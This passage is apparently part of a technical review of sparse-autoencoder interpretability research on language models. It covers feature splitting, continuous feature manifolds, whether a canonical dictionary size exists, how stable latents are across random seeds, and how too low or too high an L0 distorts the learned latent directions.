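Dorrell also derives a test for whether more latents could help. At a local optimum, a new latent can't lower the loss if every token's error vector has length at most $\lambda$. Measurements in the same paper allow a rough check on an SAE for GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents. The penalty used in training corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 3% of an activation's distance from the mean. The SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so a typical error is about 37% of that distance, or about twelve times $\lambda$.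 To pass the test, the SAE would have to explain about 99.9% of the variance. The idealized SAE would therefore keep splitting far beyond this size.

A stronger penalty makes the test easier to pass. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a consistent result for a small network that computes whether groups of four bits contain an odd number of ones. The network has 64 hidden units, and the SAEs trained on it had 32 to 1,024 latents. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or moderately higher, the estimated number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing across all sizes tested, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

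The estimate is based on how evenly the total activation is spread over the latents, so it gives little weight to latents that rarely fire. For one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents fired but the estimate was 5,600. The number of latents in use could therefore keep growing after the estimate levels off. These SAEs also used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, which restricts how finely they can split features.

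Real encoders also limit splitting. A ReLU latent fires when an activation lies far enough along the latent's encoder direction. If one activation is the average of several others, at least one of them lies at least as far along any given direction, so no latent can fire on the average alone. Dorrell deliberately leaves out the encoder to see what the objective implies by itself, which makes unlimited splitting look easier than it is.

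The argument about merging two latents also depends on the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE is not penalised for using all $k$ latents, so replacing two with one does not directly lower the loss. But it frees a place for another latent, which can reduce the error, so TopK should still favour merging while there is error left to remove.

Finally, the analysis concerns a fixed set of activations. A latent that fits one training token exactly is of little use on new text, and most SAEs train on far more tokens than they have latents. The result describes what the objective favors, but not what share of a real dictionary's latents come from splitting at a given size.

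### Continuous features

An SAE can also keep adding latents for a single feature if that feature is a manifold, meaning it varies continuously. For example, Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points spread evenly around a circle. Each latent fired on a shorter arc as the dictionary grew, and the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents.

Some geometry shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that the circle has radius 1, that the latents are evenly spaced, and that the SAE reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest latents:

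| Latents on the circle | Arc on which each latent fires | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.01 |

Four latents can reconstruct the circle perfectly with two active at a time. Adding more changes neither the error nor L0, but it reduces the L1 penalty because the active latents point closer to the activation's direction. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, going from 8 to 24 latents reduces the loss by about 0.0003 per added latent each time the circle occurs, while the first latent for a new on-or-off feature reduces it by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. Adding latents to the circle therefore lowers the average loss more only if the circle occurs more than about 3,000 times as often as the new feature, which is quite possible in a dictionary with millions of latents.

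Michaud and colleagues turn this competition into a scaling law by extending their allocation model for an SAE with $N$ latents. Feature frequencies still fall as $i^{-(1+a)}$, but every feature is now a manifold whose loss falls as $n^{-b}$ when it has $n$ latents. At the optimum, one more latent must save the same amount on every feature, which requires

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+b)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+a}{1+b}.$$

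The SAE has found a feature if this formula gives it at least one latent. When $b$ is larger than $a$, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. When $b$ is smaller than $a$, $\gamma$ is above 1, and the most common manifolds take a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets. The number of features found then grows only as

$$N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary a thousand times larger learns only about 126 times as many features. A dictionary of a million latents would learn about 7,500 features, and a third of its latents would represent the most common feature.

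One manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with $a = 0.5$ in which only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were on or off. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so about 97% of its latents went to the manifold. Setting $b = 0.05$ reproduces this result. The last latent on the manifold then reduces the loss about as much as the first latent for the three-millionth feature.

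### Hollow and solid manifolds

Whether crowding happens depends on $a$ and $b$, and neither is known for a real model. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating $a$ from the firing frequencies of latents or, very speculatively, from the rate at which language models improve with size. Published values of that rate range from 0.07 to 0.34.

To estimate $b$, they trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres in various dimensions. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling as the dictionary grew to at least 10,000 latents. In six to eight dimensions, $b$ was about 0.05, which is below every estimate of $a$. If features in language models were like these surfaces, we would expect crowding.

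Michaud and colleagues got a very different result when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. With both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider varying distance more realistic, because a feature can be present more or less strongly, and they call this probably the strongest argument against crowding.

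Dorrell's idealized SAE would not stop there, because points at different distances along a ray can share a latent. The encoder probably explains the difference, because a fixed threshold can't pick out a narrow arc at every distance. Suppose a latent fires when an activation extends more than 0.9 along the latent's direction. It then fires within 26 degrees of that direction at a distance of 1, within 63 degrees at a distance of 2, and never at a distance of 0.5.

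This explanation suggests that TopK SAEs may be less protected against splitting. TopK ranks latents against one another, and strengthening a feature doesn't change the order of the latents assigned to it. A latent could therefore be selected on the same narrow arc at any strength. Michaud and colleagues didn't test TopK on these shapes, so their reassuring result may not carry over.

The overall error curve can't show whether crowding occurs. In the model, total loss falls as $N^{-a}$ without crowding and as $N^{-b}$ with it, so the exponent of 0.16 in the GPT-4 measurements could be either $a$ or $b$. The Claude experiment on rare concepts is ambiguous in the same way, because the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as $N^{-(1+a)}$ without crowding and as $N^{-(1+b)}$ with it. Researchers have to look at the latents on particular manifolds to tell the two cases apart.

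### Manifolds in language models

Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of crowding in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Latents packed tightly onto a low-dimensional manifold should have decoder directions very similar to their neighbours'. Most latents had no such neighbour. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, which had 262K latents, all of those neighbours were dead. Many of the surviving latents fired on single digits or letters. They wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold during training and then lost some latents because they were too close together.

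*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) tests this more directly by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model tracks how many characters the current line contains. It represents this count as a position on a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of the variation between counts from 1 to 150. The researchers used crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that read several layers at once. In a dictionary with 10 million latents, ten latents covered the whole curve, usually with two active at a time.

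Dictionaries of three different sizes divided the curve in nearly the same way. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the crowding described by Michaud and colleagues doesn't occur here. Ten latents is also close to two per dimension, although each latent covers a stretch of the curve instead of serving as an axis. The division may be stable because the model's count is imprecise. Classifiers trained to read the count were typically off by about five characters, so latents covering much shorter stretches might add little.

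Some latents did split, but by another property. Three latents responded to roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters, but one fired for any line width, another preferred wide lines, and the third preferred positions near the end of the line. A manifold can thus stop gaining latents for its own variable and still gain them for combinations of that variable with others. This evidence also comes from only one feature in one model, and the researchers chose a task that the model performs very well.

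In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined several manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B, including years, colours, temperatures and days of the week. They trained SAEs of five designs with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents and L0s of 64 to 256. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, choosing the most useful first, and measured how much of the variation the chosen latents together explained. On average, this amount kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. For years, some latents fired on a particular final digit, and others carried information about the decade.

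These SAEs therefore use more latents on a manifold than its dimensions require. The experiment tested only two dictionary sizes, so it can't establish whether the number keeps growing. How latents represent a manifold also depends on L0. On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that a small group of latents reconstructed each manifold best at an L0 of about 4. At higher values, many redundant latents fired on each point, while at lower values, unrelated manifolds shared latents.

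Their results also weaken the test based on similar neighbours, because latents that cover different parts of one manifold need not point in similar directions. In a small comparison using the colour, weekday and temperature manifolds, the similarity between decoder directions failed to group the latents correctly, but grouping them by how they fired together worked. The scarcity of close neighbours in the Gemma SAEs therefore rules out only the tightest crowding.

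Differences between layers do give some indirect evidence for the crowding model, which predicts that a larger dictionary should help less in layers where manifolds are harder to cover. Zaher and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 2 9B, where a single measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly error fell with dictionary size. The measure also predicted this rate in layers left out of the fit better than depth alone did. However, an error floor would produce the same pattern by flattening the curves, and Zaher and colleagues think curvature works largely in this way. They didn't measure how many latents each manifold received.

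## Whether any dictionary size is the right one

If splitting stopped at some dictionary size, that size would be a natural choice. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough SAE might find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues turned this hope into three conditions that a canonical dictionary would have to meet:

- It is complete, with a latent for every feature the model uses.
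- It is atomic, so no latent divides into smaller meaningful parts.
- It is unique, so training again gives the same latents.

Most of the evidence on ordinary SAEs counts against all three. A theory from late 2026 explains much of that evidence while keeping the idea that a correct set of features exists.

### Completeness and stitching

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between the GPT-2 dictionaries, a method they call stitching. It turns a smaller SAE into a larger one in stages:

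1. Sort the larger SAE's latents by their highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, those below 0.7 count as novel, and the rest count as reconstruction latents.
2. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one by one. L0 rises, because more latents fire and none have left.
3. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE with which its cosine exceeds 0.7. The links form groups, such as a broad latent and the narrower ones that it split into.
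4. Swap the groups one at a time, taking out the old latents and putting in the new ones. L0 falls on average.

The original post on the method, by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the effect of adding each of 1,536 latents individually to the SAE with 768:

| Type of latent | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

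Adding all 657 novel latents cut the error by almost 10%. The full step from 768 to 1,536 latents cuts it by 18%, so new information accounts for about half of the improvement. Most swaps raise the error slightly when made alone, but swaps lower it on average once the novel latents are in place, presumably because the larger SAE's latents were trained to work together.

The threshold is rough. Bussmann and Leask call it somewhat arbitrary, and about a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. It can also mislabel latents as novel. A latent that combines three orthogonal directions equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three. But 96% of the novel latents lowered the error, so most of them probably carry something that the smaller SAE missed.

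Leask and colleagues used stitching to go from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings and found novel latents each time. The method also worked between two Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, though it needed a threshold of 0.4. These results show that the smaller dictionary in each comparison is incomplete, but they can't show that every dictionary is, because stitching only compares an SAE with a larger one. For much larger sizes, the best evidence of incompleteness is still the London boroughs missing from the 34-million-latent Claude dictionary.

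Bussmann and Leask instead pooled latents from SAEs of several sizes. They started with the 768-latent SAE, went through the larger ones in order, and added every latent whose cosine similarity with those already present was below 0.7. After they retrained the decoder, a pooled dictionary of 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, L0 was much higher because they had added latents without replacing any. A pooled dictionary of 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

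### Atomicity and meta-SAEs

To test whether latents have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, only on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about 4 of which were active for each direction, and it explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, activates meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system activates meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

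Leask and colleagues also tested the decompositions automatically. They gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent, along with descriptions of five latents, and asked which of the five matched best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, so GPT-4o-mini could often pick out Einstein just by knowing that the answer is related to science.

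The 55% figure is more informative because, by a rough estimate, four meta-latents could capture only about a tenth of each of the 49,152 directions if those directions had nothing in common. The latents therefore clearly share components. Many of the meta-latents also resemble latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. This suggests that a large dictionary's latents are partly combinations of a small dictionary's latents.

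The meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. Some of it may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case the Einstein latent has a part of its own that the meta-SAE discards. Some of the shared components may also come from absorption. The meta-SAE results show that the latents' directions are mixtures, but not whether the language model itself has a separate Einstein feature.

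### Uniqueness and the random seed

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights, but it shouldn't affect a canonical dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

The latents in an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

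Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a sublayer of Pythia-160m with different random seeds, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more seeds reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicts its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responds to fragments of words, often in other languages. The cosine similarity between the two is only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might never have learned about the citation latent.

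How much the seed matters depends on the dictionary and the training:

- Overlap falls as the dictionary grows, and also as $k$ rises.
- Longer training raises it.
- SAEs with an L1 penalty are more consistent than TopK ones. This probably helps explain why Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents when they compared their L1-trained GPT-2 SAEs with others of the same size. They also had a looser test, which used decoder directions only.

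*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 latents five times and matched 93% of the latents between runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which latents fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64, and counted how often each latent had a counterpart in the other SAEs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, latents had a counterpart about 75% of the time, but few were close to that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

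The unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To make up for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, and the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of the unstable latents often mention fragments of words, while those of the stable ones more often mention phrases and broader meanings.

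Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often divide the same region of activation space along different axes. Suppose a feature manifold is a sphere in eight dimensions, and an SAE covers it with two latents per dimension. Rotating the whole set of latents leaves the loss unchanged, so only the seed determines where they point. After a random rotation, the cosine similarity between a latent and its closest counterpart is typically about 0.65, just too low to count as a match. Two SAEs trained with different seeds would therefore appear to share no latents here, even though they represent the feature equally well.

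Two findings support this explanation. The unstable latents occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and a classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one SAE works almost as well on another. But the region that unstable latents share across SAEs is large, equivalent to roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Finding two SAEs' unstable latents in the same region is therefore a much weaker result than finding the same latents in both.

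Part of the instability comes from the training method and might go away. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of it to the encoder and decoder learning independently, and reports much better agreement between seeds when the two are aligned, for both ReLU and TopK SAEs with 65K latents. More training data also helps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have stabilized.

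SAEs can look more alike than they otherwise would when they share a seed or initialization. Archetypal SAEs, which keep each decoder direction within the range of the training data, had looked much more stable, but according to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), this is because both runs began from the same cluster centres. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so similar latents in two of them are weaker evidence of a shared feature than they seem.

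### A theory with a correct dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the opposing case. They assume that a canonical set of features exists, work out what SAEs should then learn, and test the predictions. Their starting point is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input $x$, the model's vector is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

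where the $a_i$ are $M$ fixed directions of unit length, and at most $K$ of the strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero, with none below. $M$ is the dictionary size. Peng and colleagues call $K$ the description length, and it is a maximum over inputs, whereas L0 is usually an average.

Their uniqueness theorem needs two more assumptions:

- The directions are well separated. For some constant $\gamma > 0$, any list of coefficients $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries satisfies $\lVert Av\rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v\rVert_2$, where $A$ has the $a_i$ as its columns. This makes it possible to recover the features from $f(x)$.
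- The inputs are rich. Every set of $K$ features occurs together, with strengths so varied that a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces can't contain them all.

Suppose a second dictionary has $m$ directions, at most $k$ active per input, and the same separation, and also represents every input exactly. Then $k$ cannot be below $K$, however large the second dictionary is. If $m = M$ and $k = K$, the second dictionary is the original with its directions in a different order. If $m$ is smaller than $M$, even by one, then $k$ must be at least $2K$.

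The proof of the last part links each original direction to the rival directions that sum to it, of which there are at most $k$. If $k$ is below $2K$, the links are spread out enough to pair every original direction with a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary must be at least as large as the original.

The earlier example, in which nine latents for coloured shapes brought L0 down from 2 to 1, seems to contradict this, but colour and shape had fixed strengths there. If blueness and squareness vary independently, the activations for blue squares fill a two-dimensional region, and a single "blue square" latent can only cover a line through it.

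If the theorem's assumptions hold, the right dictionary size is $M$, but that is doubtful. First letters violate richness, because no word starts with both A and B. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which SAEs don't achieve. It doesn't rule out dictionaries larger than $M$ with the same $K$, so an SAE could have all the correct latents plus some for common combinations. Those extra latents wouldn't lower the maximum number of active latents, but they could lower the average, which a sparsity penalty encourages.

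### What smaller dictionaries should learn

Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than $M$. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It assumes that the SAE has the right sparsity, $K$, and an error within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that every feature sometimes occurs without any given other one, and that strengths are well spread out. Rank the features from most to least frequent. An SAE with $m$ latents then recovers every feature whose frequency satisfies

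$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where the sum is the combined frequency of all features after the $m$th, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks and the SAE recovers more of the list, always starting from the top.

The guarantee is weak, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the sum is proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}$, so the number of guaranteed features grows only as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. Up to a constant factor, a million latents guarantee about 1,000 features if $\alpha = 2$, and about 7 if $\alpha = 1.16$, the value that the GPT-4 errors suggested.

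SAEs do much better than this in simulations. Peng and colleagues built artificial 512-dimensional data from 4,096 features, with 8 present at a time and $\alpha$ set to 1.6. When the SAEs' $k$ was also 8, between 94% and 96% of a smaller SAE's latents had a counterpart with closely matching activations in every larger SAE.

A third theorem extends the principle to parent and child features. Under its assumptions, a large enough SAE should have one latent that fires whenever the parent is present and separate latents for the children, with no absorption. This result relies heavily on the assumption that a child's strength can exceed its parent's by any factor. When the parent is only faintly present, an absorbing latent would then add too much of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent can't subtract the excess. In Chanin and colleagues' examples, parent and child had nearly equal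 strengths, so this problem didn't arise.

### Tests on two text-embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models produce one vector per text, so $k$ is the number of latents active per text instead of per token. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, with nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072, and raised $k$ from 32 for the smallest dictionary to 128 for the largest.

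The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE should also be in every larger one. Peng and colleagues paired latents one to one, requiring a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match at all five larger sizes. When they matched latents by correlated activations instead, the shares were 60% and 66%.

They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a new seed, which gives a useful comparison:

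| Dictionary size | Matched in an SAE of the same size with a new seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

At 32,768 latents, moving to both larger sizes loses only slightly more latents than changing the seed does, so most of the lost latents are probably ones that training doesn't reliably find. The latents that persist also tend to be more frequent, as the recovery principle predicts.

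SAEs trained on different texts should agree on features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets, two of which split the Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across mixtures. At most 15% of principal components (the directions of greatest variance) matched, and usually almost none did. The SAE overlap is fairly high, since latents at these sizes match only partly even when the SAEs are trained on identical data.

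The hierarchical prediction is the most surprising, because a broad latent that splits as the dictionary grows should come back in a still larger one. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect known categories of words, cities and species. On average, detection at every level of each hierarchy was best with 65K or 131K latents. For the first letter A in the Gemini SAEs, the general latent did vanish and return. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that it detected:

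| Dictionary size | $k$ | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, three other latents activated on most of the ab-, ap- and as- words in place of the general "A" latent, and each of their directions included some of the general "A" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. The largest SAE has both the general latent and the specific ones, and their directions are nearly orthogonal.

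However, $k$ was also four times higher in the largest SAE. When Peng and colleagues raised $k$ to 128 in the smaller SAEs too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too low a $k$ may be the main cause of splitting. If so, the return of the "A" latent is evidence more about L0 than about dictionary size.

### Where the two sides disagree

On completeness there is no conflict. The recovery principle predicts that smaller dictionaries lack rarer features, which is what stitching found.

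The two sides also have similar data on uniqueness, but they emphasize different measures. Paulo and Belrose look at the share of latents that match across seeds, which falls as dictionaries grow, and conclude that SAEs diverge with scale. Peng and colleagues look at the number that match, which rises from 470 to 17,856 in their own seed comparison while the share falls from 92% to 54.5%. As dictionaries grow, SAEs can therefore find more latents reliably, but the number that depend on the seed grows even faster. Whether this counts as convergence depends on what those seed-dependent latents are. The theory would explain them as features too rare for that dictionary to recover, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents fire less often. But if many of them are arbitrary axes for continuous features, a larger dictionary won't make them match across seeds.

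Researchers disagree about whether latents become more atomic as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to contain more combinations, because combinations are sparser. Peng and colleagues expect the combinations to separate into their parts, given enough latents and a high enough $k$. To support their views, Leask and colleagues broke down the latents of a large SAE into ones like those of a small SAE, while Peng and colleagues broke down the latents of a small SAE into those of a large one. For instance, a latent for "transform" in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-latent SAE is a mixture of their largest SAE's latents for the word itself, the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. So being able to write one set of latents in terms of another doesn't show which set is more basic.

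The experiments also differ in ways that could explain the results. Leask and colleagues' SAEs had the same penalty at every size and an L0 that stayed near 43, and Peng and colleagues would expect mixtures under those conditions. A vector that summarizes a passage for a search engine may also have a simpler structure than one that a language model uses to compute its next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Another test would be to train a meta-SAE on Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary, where there should be much less to decompose than in Leask and colleagues' SAEs.

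Raising $k$ doesn't clearly make latents more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds at higher $k$. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs with 32,768 latents, doubling $k$ from 64 to 128 lowered the share of latents that persisted at larger dictionary sizes from 48% to 39% for Gemini and raised it only from 39% to 42% for Nemotron.

No experiment has yet found a size at which a dictionary stops gaining features, so even if $M$ exists, nobody can set $n$ equal to it. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. When they used single latents to classify text in eight datasets, the best dictionary size varied across datasets. Larger dictionaries generally did worse in a test of removing one concept without disturbing others.

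## Whether there is a correct L0

Most SAE papers treat L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 for several designs, rate the one with the lowest curve as best, and leave the reader to decide how many active latents are acceptable. The blog post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* argues against this practice. It says the practice assumes that a lower error at the same L0 means a better SAE, and that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other.

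*Sparse but Wrong* (David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) shows that lowering L0 changes the directions of an SAE's latents as well as making fewer of them fire. Both assumptions above would be plausible if the directions stayed the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE has a correct L0 and that most public SAEs have an L0 below it.

### Five features and an L0 of 1.8

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest example has five features with orthogonal directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so inputs contain $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ features on average. They call this average the true L0. One feature, here called A, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. They use BatchTopK SAEs, which allow a fractional L0.

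At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. For an L0 of 1.8, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct latents, but the SAE moved away from them during training. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of feature A's direction, but none of one another's. With a correlation of −0.4 instead, each of the four picked up a negative amount of A's direction. With no correlation, the latents didn't mix features. The mixing got worse as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

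Negative correlations are common in language because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering a language model with this latent would also push its activations away from Harry Potter, and the negative of a feature's direction may not represent anything in the model. They suspect this helps explain why steering with SAE latents often works less well than hoped.

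### Why mixing lowers the error

This mixing is called feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) first described it in SAEs with too few latents. The paper's simplest case has two orthogonal features and one latent. Suppose the latent fires whenever the first feature is present. The SAE's output then can't reflect whether the second feature is present, so the best reconstruction uses that feature's average strength. The learned offset supplies the average for inputs where the latent is inactive. When the latent fires, it adds the difference between that average and the average for inputs where it is active.

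| Relation of the second feature to the first | Present if the first is | Present if the first isn't | Best amount in the offset | Best amount in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Child of the first | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on these four cases, and the SAEs mixed in the second feature with the sign given in the last column. For the child feature, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. This is slightly more than 0.2, probably because the encoder mixes the features too, so the latent fires more strongly when both are present.

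A strong L1 penalty stopped the hedging only for the positively correlated feature. In that case, a mixed latent also fires when the second feature occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. Mixing in a child feature or a negative amount of a feature never makes the latent fire more often, so a sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it. With a second latent, the SAE learned both correlated features exactly, even with a weak penalty.

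A low L0 causes the same problem even in a dictionary that has a latent for every feature. If only a few latents can fire, some features will be present while their latents are inactive, which has the same effect on that input as having no latents for them. Suppose that one feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with a second feature on another 40%, and that only one latent can fire at a time. With the correct latents, the average squared error is 0.40. Replacing the first feature's latent with a mixture of 60% the first feature and 40% the second lowers the error to 0.15.

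*Sparse but Wrong* proves that some mixing always helps. Take an SAE with the correct latents, and tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$ by an amount $\varepsilon$. On an input where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present without its latent, the squared error in the plane of the two features is

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2},$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' strengths. As $\varepsilon$ rises from zero, this falls at an initial rate of $2m_im_j$. On every other input, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt is always an improvement. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local optimum, and training will move away from it.

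The proof leaves out the offset, so it predicts positive mixing for any two features that ever occur together. In the five-feature experiment, however, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The offset probably explains the difference, as it does in the table.

### Fifty features and the error curve

A larger example has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common is present on about 35% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and an average input contains 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

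- At 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for frequent features were the worst.
- At 11, the SAE learned all 50 features exactly.
- At 18, many latents were correct, but others were mixtures.

They then built an SAE from the 50 correct directions, restricted it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained one. The correct dictionary had a higher error (4.88) than the trained SAE (2.73) because it had only five latents available for the 11 features present. It leaves out the weakest six or so, and each adds roughly 0.8 to the squared error.

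On a plot of error against L0, the correct dictionary therefore looks worse than the trained one, and researchers choosing between designs would reject it. The trained SAE had lower error at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents bore almost no relation to the features.

### Why too low is worse than too high

An L0 that is too high also leads to wrong latents, but for a different reason. Suppose two orthogonal features have directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an SAE has the latents $f_1 - 0.2f_2$ and $f_2 - 0.2f_1$. If only the first feature is present, firing the first latent at about 1.04 and the second at about 0.21 reconstructs it perfectly. The wrong latents therefore do as well as the correct ones when two can fire where one would be enough, so training favours neither set.

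*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, another post about the same work, examines this in a model with 20 features, of which about five are present at a time. One frequent feature is positively correlated with all the others. At an L0 of 4, the SAE no longer had a latent for that feature and mixed it into all the other latents. At 3, the latents for the ten or so most frequent features were completely broken. At 6, some latents were slightly wrong, with no systematic pattern. At 8, most were badly wrong, so a high L0 isn't a safe default. Raising L0 above 5 damaged the latents for rare features first, while lowering it below 5 damaged those for frequent features first.

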